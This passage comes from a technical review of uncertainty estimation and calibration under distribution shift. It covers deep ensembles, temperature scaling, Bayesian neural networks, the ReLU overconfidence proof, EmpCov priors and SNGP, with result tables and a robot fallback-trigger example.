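| Last-layer dropout | 6.9, 13.6, 29.2 | 36.4 | 3.4, 7.1, 12.3 | 14.5 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 5.8, 13.5, 27.5 | 30.8 | 6.5, 10.6, 14.8 | 16.8 |

These numbers come from fairly small networks trained from scratch, whereas someone building a robot in 2026 would probably start from a large pretrained model. They are useful for comparing methods under equal conditions, but not for predicting the calibration error of a current system.

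Calibration got worse with shift for every method. The ensemble on ImageNet came closest to being an exception, since its calibration error did not rise at every step. Krishnan and Tickoo reported a rank correlation between shift strength and calibration error of 0.6 for the ensemble and 1.0 for the other methods that Ovadia and colleagues had tested on ImageNet, whose error rose at every step. The ensemble still ended with a median calibration error of 9% at strength 5.

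Calibration on familiar data poorly predicted calibration under shift. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower calibration error than the ensemble in the milder conditions (2.2% against 3.1% at the lower quartile) but a much higher one in the harsher conditions (18.0% against 11.0% at the upper quartile). An engineer who compared the two on mildly blurred images could easily have picked the method with worse calibration under stronger shift.

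Temperature scaling fell behind because its single parameter suits the data used to fit it. It still did better than no correction on both sets of photographs, but it did worse on the advertisements, where the median Brier score was 0.391 with temperature scaling and 0.385 without (lower is better). This is possibly because the uncorrected network was slightly underconfident on familiar advertisements. The fitted temperature would then have been below 1, which raises confidence on every input, including the shifted ones.

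### Why ensembles came out ahead

Ensembles had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and did best on most measures of uncertainty. They also did best on the newsgroup posts, where only their entropy was consistently higher on posts from the other ten groups than on familiar ones. A trigger based on entropy could therefore have caught some of the unfamiliar posts. Temperature scaling hardly raised the uncertainty on those posts.

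Most of the gain came from the first five networks, so an engineer could use an ensemble half the size of the study's and lose little.

The ensemble did best in the comparison but was still unreliable. On CIFAR-10 at strength 5, its calibration error was above 25% for about a quarter of the corruption types. Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on DNA sequences. The networks had learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and were then given sequences from those classes and 60 others. Fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were correct, and the other methods did worse. This figure depends on the share of sequences from unknown classes, since every prediction on those counts as an error. A trigger that flags predictions with confidence below 0.9 would have missed all of these errors.

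### Results that break the pattern

On MNIST, variational inference performed best under shift. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but as the digits were rotated or moved sideways, its Brier score became much better than that of any other method, and it made far fewer high-confidence errors. Its predictions also had higher entropy on letters, while most of the other methods were confident about them. The methods ranked differently on the other datasets, which weakens the experiments from 2015 to 2017 that used MNIST to show how a method would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

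Variational inference was hard to apply to larger networks. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made only part of the network Bayesian, removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function and searched carefully for good starting values. They did not get it to work on ImageNet or on the recurrent network for text.

On the advertisements it failed outright, with a Brier score of 0.512 and a calibration error of 25.4% at all three quartiles. About a quarter of the advertisements in the data received a click. A model that answered "no click" with complete certainty every time would be wrong on that quarter and would get almost exactly these scores, so the network had probably learned to ignore its input. (The Brier scores in the study's tables are sums over the classes and can reach 2, although its formula divides by the number of classes.)

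The researchers shifted the advertising data by giving each categorical feature a set probability of having its value replaced with a random one. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook them once the probability passed 60%. The ensemble's median calibration error was 10.0%, in the middle of the methods tested, compared with 8.5% for dropout and 9.7% for the plain network. The ensemble's ability to tell likely clicks from unlikely ones also declined faster than the other methods' did.

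A forecaster who ignored the advertisement and always gave a 25% chance of a click would get a Brier score of about 0.38. At the upper quartile of shift, dropout scored 0.393, the ensemble 0.395 and the plain network 0.409. Under heavy shift, using the average click rate would therefore have been better than using any of these models. Similarly, the robot in the earlier worked example would have done better to hand over every time.

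Dropout also did worse on photographs than the study's summary suggests. Ovadia and colleagues write that it consistently beat temperature scaling and the last-layer methods on images. Their ImageNet table shows that dropout had a lower median calibration error than temperature scaling (4.3% against 7.2%) but a worse Brier score (0.754, against 0.726 for temperature scaling and 0.733 for the plain network). Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its predictions were worse overall. On CIFAR-10 at strength 5, dropout had a higher average calibration error than temperature scaling (24% against 20%), because it did better on some corruptions but much worse on others.

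The last-layer methods promised some of the benefit of a Bayesian network with little extra computation, but they were disappointing. Ovadia and colleagues report that both did worse than the plain network on shifted images and on house numbers, and gave more confident wrong answers on text. This makes sense if damage to an image distorts the features before they reach the last layer. The detailed results are more mixed, though. On CIFAR-10, the differences from the plain network were small at most shift strengths. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout had a lower calibration error than the plain network (7.1% against 10.2%) and a slightly better Brier score.

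### Calibration and the detection of shift

A fallback trigger might instead need to detect whether the inputs have changed. Krishnan and Tickoo tested this by comparing the entropy of predictions on clean images with that on images under the strongest Gaussian blur. Their score is the probability that a blurred image gets higher entropy than a clean one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean or blurred | CIFAR-10, familiar or house number | ImageNet, clean or blurred |
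|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.4% | 96.5% | 93.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 92.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Ensemble of ten | 90.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.6% | 91.5% | 96.4% |
| Variational inference | 85.9% | 93.9% | 96.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the badly calibrated plain network detected the shift better than the ensemble, dropout or variational inference, but on ImageNet the order reversed. Ranking inputs by uncertainty does not require calibration, so a designer who only wants to detect shift could do well with a method that ranked near the bottom of the study for calibration. However, a method that detects blur may also flag many images that the network still classifies correctly.

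### What changed after the study

Ovadia and colleagues argued that tests of uncertainty are most meaningful under shift, because a simple correction such as temperature scaling already works well on familiar data. They released their code and their models' predictions so that others could add a method to the comparison without retraining the rest. *Uncertainty Baselines* (2021) provided shared code for training and testing such methods on images, text and tables. Researchers commonly began to report calibration on both clean and corrupted images and to include an ensemble in the comparison.

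Krishnan and Tickoo used the released predictions in this way. They also got variational inference to work on ImageNet by starting from the weights of a trained network, whereas the earlier attempt had started from scratch. At strength 5, variational inference had a median calibration error of 11.4%, lower than dropout's but higher than the ensemble's.

They then changed the training objective. During training, their method sorts predictions into four groups, by whether the prediction is accurate and whether its entropy is below a threshold, and it rewards a high value of

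$$\text{AvU} = \frac{n_{\text{accurate, certain}} + n_{\text{inaccurate, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}}.$$

Confident mistakes and correct answers given with low confidence both lower this value. With the new objective, the median error on ImageNet at strength 5 fell to 4.5%, half that of the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the new method had the lower average error (13.7% against 16.1%), but the ensemble had the lower median (10.5% against 11.1%). The reported results average 128 passes per prediction, though fewer passes gave similar results on ImageNet.

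Another repetition of the protocol puts the ranking of ensembles above temperature scaling in doubt. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on corrupted versions of both. For a 28-layer network with very wide layers, the calibration errors were as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
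|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.2% | 15.7% | 5.8% | 18.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.9% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Ensemble | 1.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.6% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 12.7% |

Here a single network with temperature scaling was better calibrated on corrupted images than an uncorrected ensemble, as was a 50-layer network that Joy and colleagues tested. They trained only one ensemble of each kind, so small differences may be chance, but the result went the same way in all four comparisons. The ensembles were still more accurate. Ovadia and colleagues had compared the two methods as alternatives, but an engineer can use both. On CIFAR-10 the combination had the lowest calibration error of the four options, yet its error on corrupted images was still about 17 times its error on clean ones. These results don't show whether the ranking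 holds for shifts that were not made with software.

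## 2018 to 2021: why networks stay confident far from their training data

The 2019 tests measured how much more slowly confidence falls than accuracy as images get worse, but did not explain why. Between 2018 and 2021, some researchers studied how networks extrapolate and proved that a common kind of network becomes almost certain of its predictions once an input is large enough. Others computed the Bayesian average far more exactly than the usual methods do, and found that this more exact average could do worse than ordinary training on damaged images.

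### The proof for ReLU networks

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

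The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants, so the logits depend on the input $x$ in a simple way:

$$z(x) = Vx + a.$$

A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many on–off patterns. Each pattern has its own $V$ and $a$ and applies in one region of the input space. These regions have flat sides and are convex, which means the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

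Now multiply the input by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. If the line left a region and later returned to it, the region would not be convex. The line therefore visits each region at most once, and because there are finitely many regions, it must end in one that it never leaves. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. If class $k$ has the largest $v_k\cdot x$, its probability is

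$$\hat{p}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l-a_k}}.$$

Every $(v_k-v_l)\cdot x$ is positive, so each term of the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability tends to 1. The gap between the winning class's logit and the others keeps growing with distance, although there is no training data in that region to justify it.

The theorem assumes that no two rows of $V$ are identical, since two classes with identical rows would keep the same gap between their logits however much the input was scaled up. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it.

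Temperature scaling cannot help, because confidence still approaches 1 far from the training data when the logits are divided by $T$. With $T=2$, the network reaches a given confidence roughly twice as far out. Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold also fails, because confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1.

The theorem describes a limit as inputs are scaled towards infinity, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images. They multiplied images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. For every dataset, the confidence still exceeded 95% on more than 98% of the resulting images. Multiplying by 8.1 pushes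 about seven in eight values past the maximum, so the images cut back after that scaling are nearly white.

Inputs such as distances or forces may have no such upper limit. If a programmer gives a network millimetres where it expects metres, the input is 1,000 times too large, which is the kind of scaling the theorem describes.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence to noise, including the most misleading variations of each noise image that they could find. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3% without raising the test error. On the objects of CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images, average confidence stayed at 76.4%. Scaling up noise could still bring the confidence to 99.9%, though the median scaling factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Guaranteeing low confidence far from the training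 data requires a different architecture, such as the one in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), which adds a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs to the classifier.

### A Gaussian over the weights

The theorem concerns a single network with fixed weights. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) studied what happens when a Gaussian distribution replaces the fixed weights, as in variational inference, SWAG or the Laplace approximation.

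With two classes, a network needs only one logit $f$, and the first class has probability $S(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$. A Gaussian over the weights makes the logit for an input $x$ approximately Gaussian as well, with a mean $m(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$. The average probability is then approximately

$$p(x) \approx S\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}\right).$$

A larger variance pulls the probability towards one half. In the outermost region the mean grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so write it as $\alpha m_1$. The standard deviation grows in proportion to $\alpha$ too, so the variance is about $\alpha^2 v_1$. For large $\alpha$ the 1 under the root no longer matters, and $\alpha$ cancels:

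$$p(\alpha x) \;\to\; S\!\left(\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{\pi v_1/8}}\right).$$

Confidence therefore levels off below 1, but not necessarily at one half. Suppose the logit is $wx$ and the slope $w$ has a mean of 2. Confidence levels off at 0.69 if the standard deviation of $w$ is 4, but at 0.96 if it is 1, in which case a trigger with a threshold of 0.80 would never fire. More training data usually narrows the distribution over the weights, so it can raise this limit even if none of the new data comes from the region in question.

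Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough to keep the limit below 1. Their proofs cover two classes, and they tested networks with more classes by experiment. They multiplied noise images by 2,000 and measured the average confidence:

| Training data | Ordinary network | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers | No preference among classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
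| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 10% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% | 1% |

The last-layer method did well on three datasets but failed almost completely on MNIST, so "fixes" in the paper's title is too strong. The test was also favourable to the method, because the researchers had chosen the width of the prior partly for its effect on noise images. A wider prior lowers confidence on familiar images too. On CIFAR-10's own test images, average confidence fell from 97.1% to 92.8% with the last-layer method and to 86.5% with the all-layer version.

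### Infinitely many units

In a follow-up, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of units. Take a ReLU unit with one input that switches on at the point $c$. Beyond that point its output is $x-c$, and if its outgoing weight is random, it adds a variance proportional to $(x-c)^2$. A finite number of such units gives a variance that grows like $x^2$, which is only enough to keep pace with the mean. If the switching points instead continue at even spacing for ever, more units come into play the further out one goes, and the total variance is proportional to

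$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

The mean still grows like $\alpha$, but the standard deviation now grows like $\alpha^{3/2}$. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the probability tends to $1/2$ with two classes, or $1/K$ with $K$ classes. The proof relies on the approximate formula for the average probability and on treating the network as linear in its weights.

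The researchers add a random function with mean zero and this variance to the output of a trained network, so they don't have to build the infinitely many units. The added variance is negligible near the training data, so predictions there hardly change. It also has little effect on inputs that are only somewhat unfamiliar, so they also apply the same construction to the network's hidden layers, where two images with similar pixels can lie far apart. The method in effect makes uncertainty depend on distance from the training data, which other methods do more directly.

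With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, adding the correction to the last-layer Laplace method reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted by mistake from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST and from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10. A deep ensemble accepted 23.0% for MNIST and 51.0% for CIFAR-10. Without tuning the correction on noise images, the CIFAR-10 share was 29.6%, so nearly all of the gain there came from the tuning. The tuning also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the correction helped only slightly, as one would expect if blurred photographs lie close to the training data.

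### An ensemble far from the data

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately. Take three members that each compute a logit $wx$ from a single number $x$ and give the first class the probability $S(wx)$. The table shows their average probability for two sets of slopes $w$:

| Input $x$ | Slopes 1, 2 and 3 | Slopes 1, 2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
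| 1 | 0.855 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.661 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.667 |

In the first ensemble all the slopes are positive, so every member's probability tends to 1 and so does the average. In the second, two probabilities tend to 1 and the third to 0, so the average tends to 2/3.

Far from the data, an ensemble's confidence is the share of its members that predict the winning class. The Gaussian with a mean slope of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 behaves like an ensemble with infinitely many members. About 97.7% of its slopes are positive, so the exact limit of its confidence is 0.977, close to the 0.96 from the approximate formula.

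Far enough from the training data, each member of an ensemble is close to certain, and moving further out makes no difference. With five members and two classes, the ensemble's confidence then settles near 1, 0.8 or 0.6, depending on how many members predict the same class. A trigger that fires when confidence falls below 0.90 would fire if a single member predicted a different class, but would not fire at any distance if all five predicted the same one. In both columns of the table, confidence rises with distance, whereas a trigger needs it to fall.

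### Why members share errors

A vote among an ensemble's members gives a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. The members of a standard deep ensemble share an architecture, a training objective, and training examples, including any mislabeled ones. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, all the members can learn to recognize cows by the grass, and starting from different initial weights does not correct this. The members of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensemble, which agreed most on the letter I after training on digits, probably shared a similar mistake.

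In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) drew networks from the posterior in three runs, each with its own random start, and compared the averaged predictions of one run with those of the other two. Their figures can be used to estimate how many errors are shared. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the predictions were right about 71% of the time, and the two sets of predictions named the same class for 86% of the images. Both sets can have been right on at most 71% of the images, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 15%, which is more than half of all the errors. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the two sets would have agreed on only about 51% of the images.

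These are averages over hundreds of networks, and two single networks would probably agree less often. But the way these runs worked doesn't fully explain the overlap, because an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks agreed with the sampled posterior on 79% of the corrupted images, so the two methods gave the same wrong answer on at least 8%.

### A more exact posterior

Deep ensembles, dropout and variational inference only approximate the full Bayesian average, which seemed a likely reason for their poor calibration under shift. To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the network's weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion over a landscape whose shape depends on the posterior. The particle's position at the end of the simulation becomes the next sample if it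 passes a check that corrects for simulation errors.

For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 simulation steps, and every step used the whole training set. The researchers kept 720 samples. The computation, spread over 512 of Google's AI chips, was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, whereas they trained the ordinary network with 500. They describe the method as impractical for most purposes and used it as a measuring instrument. (Their network had smooth units in place of ReLUs, which made the simulation work better.)

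| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Sampled posterior | 89.6% | 70.9% |

The sampled posterior was the most accurate of the four on clean images but no better than a single ordinary network on corrupted ones. The second column averages over all types and strengths of corruption, and the sampled posterior did much worse in some cases. It classified 44% of the most strongly pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary training, even though it was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images. People can still easily recognise these pixelated images. Izmailov and colleagues suggested that approximate methods may do well on corrupted data because they approximate the posterior poorly.

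### Pixels that are always black

Later that year, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proposed an explanation. In MNIST, some pixels near the edge are black, with the value zero, in every training image. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If pixel $k$ is always zero, its weight $w_k$ never affects any output during training, and the probability of the training data $D$ does not depend on it. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights $w_{\text{rest}}$, Bayes' rule gives

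$$p(w_k, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})\;p(w_k).$$

The last factor does not depend on the data, so the posterior for $w_k$ is the same as its prior. Every network drawn from the posterior therefore has random weights on that pixel. This is harmless while the pixel stays black, but when noise or a camera fault brightens it, each network adds a random amount to the input of each first-layer unit. For MNIST, the researchers' main Gaussian prior had a standard deviation of 0.1. If 100 such pixels each rise by 1, the input to every first-layer unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$.

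Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, which pushes a pixel's unused weights to zero. The network then gives the same output whether the pixel is black or white. Without weight decay, these weights would stay at their random starting values, so using a single network would not by itself give this protection.

Always-black pixels are a special case of a linear dependency. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training data. Their contribution to a unit is

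$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

The second term is zero throughout training, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels unequal, this random difference affects the prediction. The same would happen if two wheel sensors on a robot always agreed during training and one later failed. Izmailov and colleagues proved the general result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs, and a matching one for convolutional networks, where the relation has to hold within the small patches that the first layer processes.

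Under this explanation, noise should do harm because it breaks relations between neighbouring pixels, while moving a digit sideways should do little harm because it leaves the patches unchanged. In the experiments, the Bayesian average coped well with shifted and rotated digits and badly with noise. With a fully connected network on MNIST, its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 43.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary training. Noise added only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least harmed the Bayesian average but hardly affected ordinary training. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

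A small training set leaves more directions without data, and with small training sets the Bayesian average did worse than ordinary training even without a shift. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average reached 53.4% accuracy and ordinary training reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they were level. This matters for robots because their training sets are often small, though this sampling method would be an unlikely choice for a robot.

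Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average ordinary networks, each with its unused weights close to zero. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG also start from ordinary training. However, if all the averaged networks ignore an input, changing it does not affect their predictions. A trigger based on their confidence would therefore not fire if something new in a robot's view changed only such inputs.

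### Priors that follow the data

If the prior supplies the random weights, a different prior might remove them. Izmailov and colleagues proposed one for the first layer, which they call EmpCov:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior is wide in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and it holds the weights close to zero in directions where they never vary, because $\Sigma$ contributes nothing there. Computing the prior requires the training inputs but not their labels.

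On CIFAR-10 and with a fully connected network on MNIST, the new prior improved accuracy under most kinds of shift and made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles. It helped most with noise and with photographs from another source. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, however, the Bayesian average still did worse than a single ordinary network. With a convolutional network on MNIST, the gain was small. A second prior restricts the sum of the weights in each filter, which keeps the first layer from reacting strongly when a whole patch gets brighter. Adding it improved results substantially.

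Neither prior addresses misleading patterns in the training data. In MNIST training images, the researchers planted ten pixels that revealed the correct digit, then removed them for testing. With a fully connected network, accuracy was 90.8% under the standard Gaussian prior and 87.0% under EmpCov. The planted pixels varied strongly in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights.

They also tried an older idea, sharpening the posterior so that it concentrates on the best-fitting networks. The first team had found that this closed the gap to ordinary training on noisy MNIST digits, and expected the same on CIFAR-10. In the second study, sharpening helped with some kinds of noise but gave worse results on some other kinds of damage, and it brought little improvement on average.

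### Calibration apart from accuracy

The fall to 44% is in accuracy, which can fall without a loss of calibration. In both studies, the calibration results are less dramatic than the accuracy results. In the first, the sampled posterior had poor accuracy on most types of corruption, but its expected calibration error was sometimes better and sometimes worse than other methods'.

In the second, which used a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average's mean calibration error was lower than a single ordinary network's. Under strong corruption, its calibration error was much higher than a deep ensemble's. On strongly pixelated images and images with random black and white dots, where it also lost accuracy, its calibration error was higher even than the single network's. With the EmpCov prior, the Bayesian average consistently matched the ensemble on calibration error and log-likelihood.

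The first study also shows that an average of predictions can be calibrated even when the individual predictions are not. For some test images, some sampled networks gave the true class a probability close to 1 and others a probability close to 0. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that "a mixture of overconfident experts can still make well-calibrated predictions". As in the example with three slopes, the average is calibrated only if the overconfident networks disagree in the right proportion. Tests on familiar images can confirm that they do, but the proportion may not hold for unfamiliar images.

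The sampled posterior detected unfamiliar classes slightly better than a deep ensemble. It gave a familiar CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a house number 88.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good measure of uncertainty should also not collapse on damaged images that are still clearly recognisable, so a Bayesian network's accuracy on them matters even if the network is used only to flag unfamiliar inputs. With such a collapse, a robot would hand over control whenever its camera image got a little noisy.

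### Whether the samples represent the posterior

Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a sampling method has found all the important parts of a posterior. They compared the variation within each run with the variation between runs, which should be about the same if all the runs explore the same set of networks. The two were nearly equal for 91% of the predicted probabilities on clean CIFAR-10 images but very different for some of the weights, so the runs had explored different sets of networks that mostly made similar predictions. One run agreed with the other two 94% of the time on clean images and 86% of the time on corrupted ones. The evidence that the runs had converged is therefore weaker for corrupted images, on which the Bayesian average did badly.

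The argument about black pixels follows from Bayes' rule and holds for the exact posterior, so it does not depend on the sampling. Because it depends on the prior, a defender of Bayesian methods can accept it and blame the standard Gaussian prior. The most direct test of the mechanism also used MNIST, so it supports the explanation better for noisy digits than for pixelated photographs.

Engineers commonly train networks on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of their images. With such training, a sampled posterior might not fall as far behind on pixelated images as it did in these experiments. Both studies left out the altered copies, even for the ordinary networks, because they do not fit the Bayesian formula cleanly. Leaving them out can reverse a result, such as the 2020 finding by Wenzel and colleagues that Bayesian networks do poorly unless the posterior is sharpened. When Izmailov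 and colleagues reran the code from that study with one common type of network, sharpening raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with the altered copies but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without them.

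## From 2019: distance measures, recalibration and conformal prediction

An ensemble or a Bayesian neural network gives a warning only if its members disagree, but they may all agree about an input that none has learned anything about. From 2019, researchers worked on methods that do not need this disagreement. Some measure how far an input lies from the training data. Recalibration methods correct the model's confidence using data from the new setting, and conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction, with a width based on past errors.

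### Distance from the training data

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020) argued that good uncertainty estimates must depend instead on an input's distance from the training data.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give the argument in full. They suppose that nature may choose the worst possible answers for inputs outside the training domain. The forecast with the best worst-case Brier score or log-likelihood is then

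$$p(y\mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) + \bigl(1-\pi(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain and $K$ is the number of classes. If a network gives 0.95 to one of four classes and $\pi(x)$ is 0.5, the forecast for that class is 0.60. Computing it requires some measure of how unfamiliar the input is.

Assuming the worst case can be too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues mention a pickup truck shown to a network that has a class for trucks but not for pickups, where predicting "truck" is better than giving every class equal probability. The same is true of predicting "dog" for a blurred photograph of a dog.

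### SNGP

Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which makes predictions by comparing an input with the training examples. The comparison uses the features $h(x)$ that the earlier layers compute:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert^2\bigr).$$

This similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Far from all the training examples, every similarity is close to zero. The logits then return to zero and their variance rises to its maximum, so the classes get equal probabilities.

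An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with a row for every training example. SNGP avoids this by passing the features through about a thousand cosine functions with fixed random weights, which gives a vector $\phi(x)$. It learns output weights $\beta$ together with the rest of the network. During the last pass through the training data, it also adds up a matrix that records which directions of $\phi$ the examples covered. For two classes, with $p_i$ the predicted probability for example $i$ and $\tau$ a constant from the prior, this is

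$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}.$$

For a new input, the logit is $m(x)=\phi(x)^\top\beta$ and its variance is $v(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$. The method converts these to a probability with the same approximate formula that Kristiadi and colleagues used, which shrinks the logit as its variance grows. This is a last-layer Laplace approximation, except that the features $\phi(x)$ are cosines. Because cosines are bounded, the logits can't grow without limit as they do in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Each prediction needs only one pass through the network.

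### Feature collapse

The Gaussian process measures distance between features, so it can't detect a difference that the earlier layers have discarded. For example, a robot's network that learns to sort red bins from blue ones needs only colour, so it may map a red fire extinguisher to the same features as a red bin. This overlap between the features of unfamiliar and familiar inputs is called feature collapse.

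*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates the problem on two moon-shaped clusters of points. A Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained network predicted with certainty even away from the data. The problem does not show up in the network's accuracy. On the same kind of data, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that both reached about 99% accuracy, although only one had collapsed features.

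To prevent collapse, SNGP tries to keep distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from having large effects. SNGP relies on residual blocks, which output $x+g(x)$, the input plus a correction $g(x)$. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most $a<1$, it can cancel at most a fraction $a$ of the distance between two inputs, so the block preserves at least a fraction $1-a$. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit during training. At each step, it estimates how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if the estimate is too high.

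The guarantee weakens with depth. With ten blocks and $a=0.5$, the lower bound is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, so two inputs could end up a thousand times closer together than they began. The upper bound is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The proof also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, but most networks compress their inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strict preservation is impossible, and loosen the limit because a tight one lowers accuracy.

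*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) adapts spectral normalisation to vision transformers by applying it to the output layers, where it strictly enforces only the upper bound. A network that mapped every image to the same point would satisfy an upper bound, so this does not rule out collapse in the layers below.

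Even a network that perfectly preserves distances between input images can give poor uncertainty estimates if differences in pixel values are a poor guide to what matters. For example, in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 10. Adding a cable on the floor that changes 50 pixels by 0.5 moves it only about 3.5, although the cable might trip a robot.

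### Which part of SNGP helps

Liu and colleagues trained versions with only one of the two changes. These are the expected calibration errors on corrupted images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 15.3% | 25.8% | 10.3% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 15.0% | 26.8% | 7.4% |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 10.0% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| SNGP (both) | 9.9% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
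| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 9.2% | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 4.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% |

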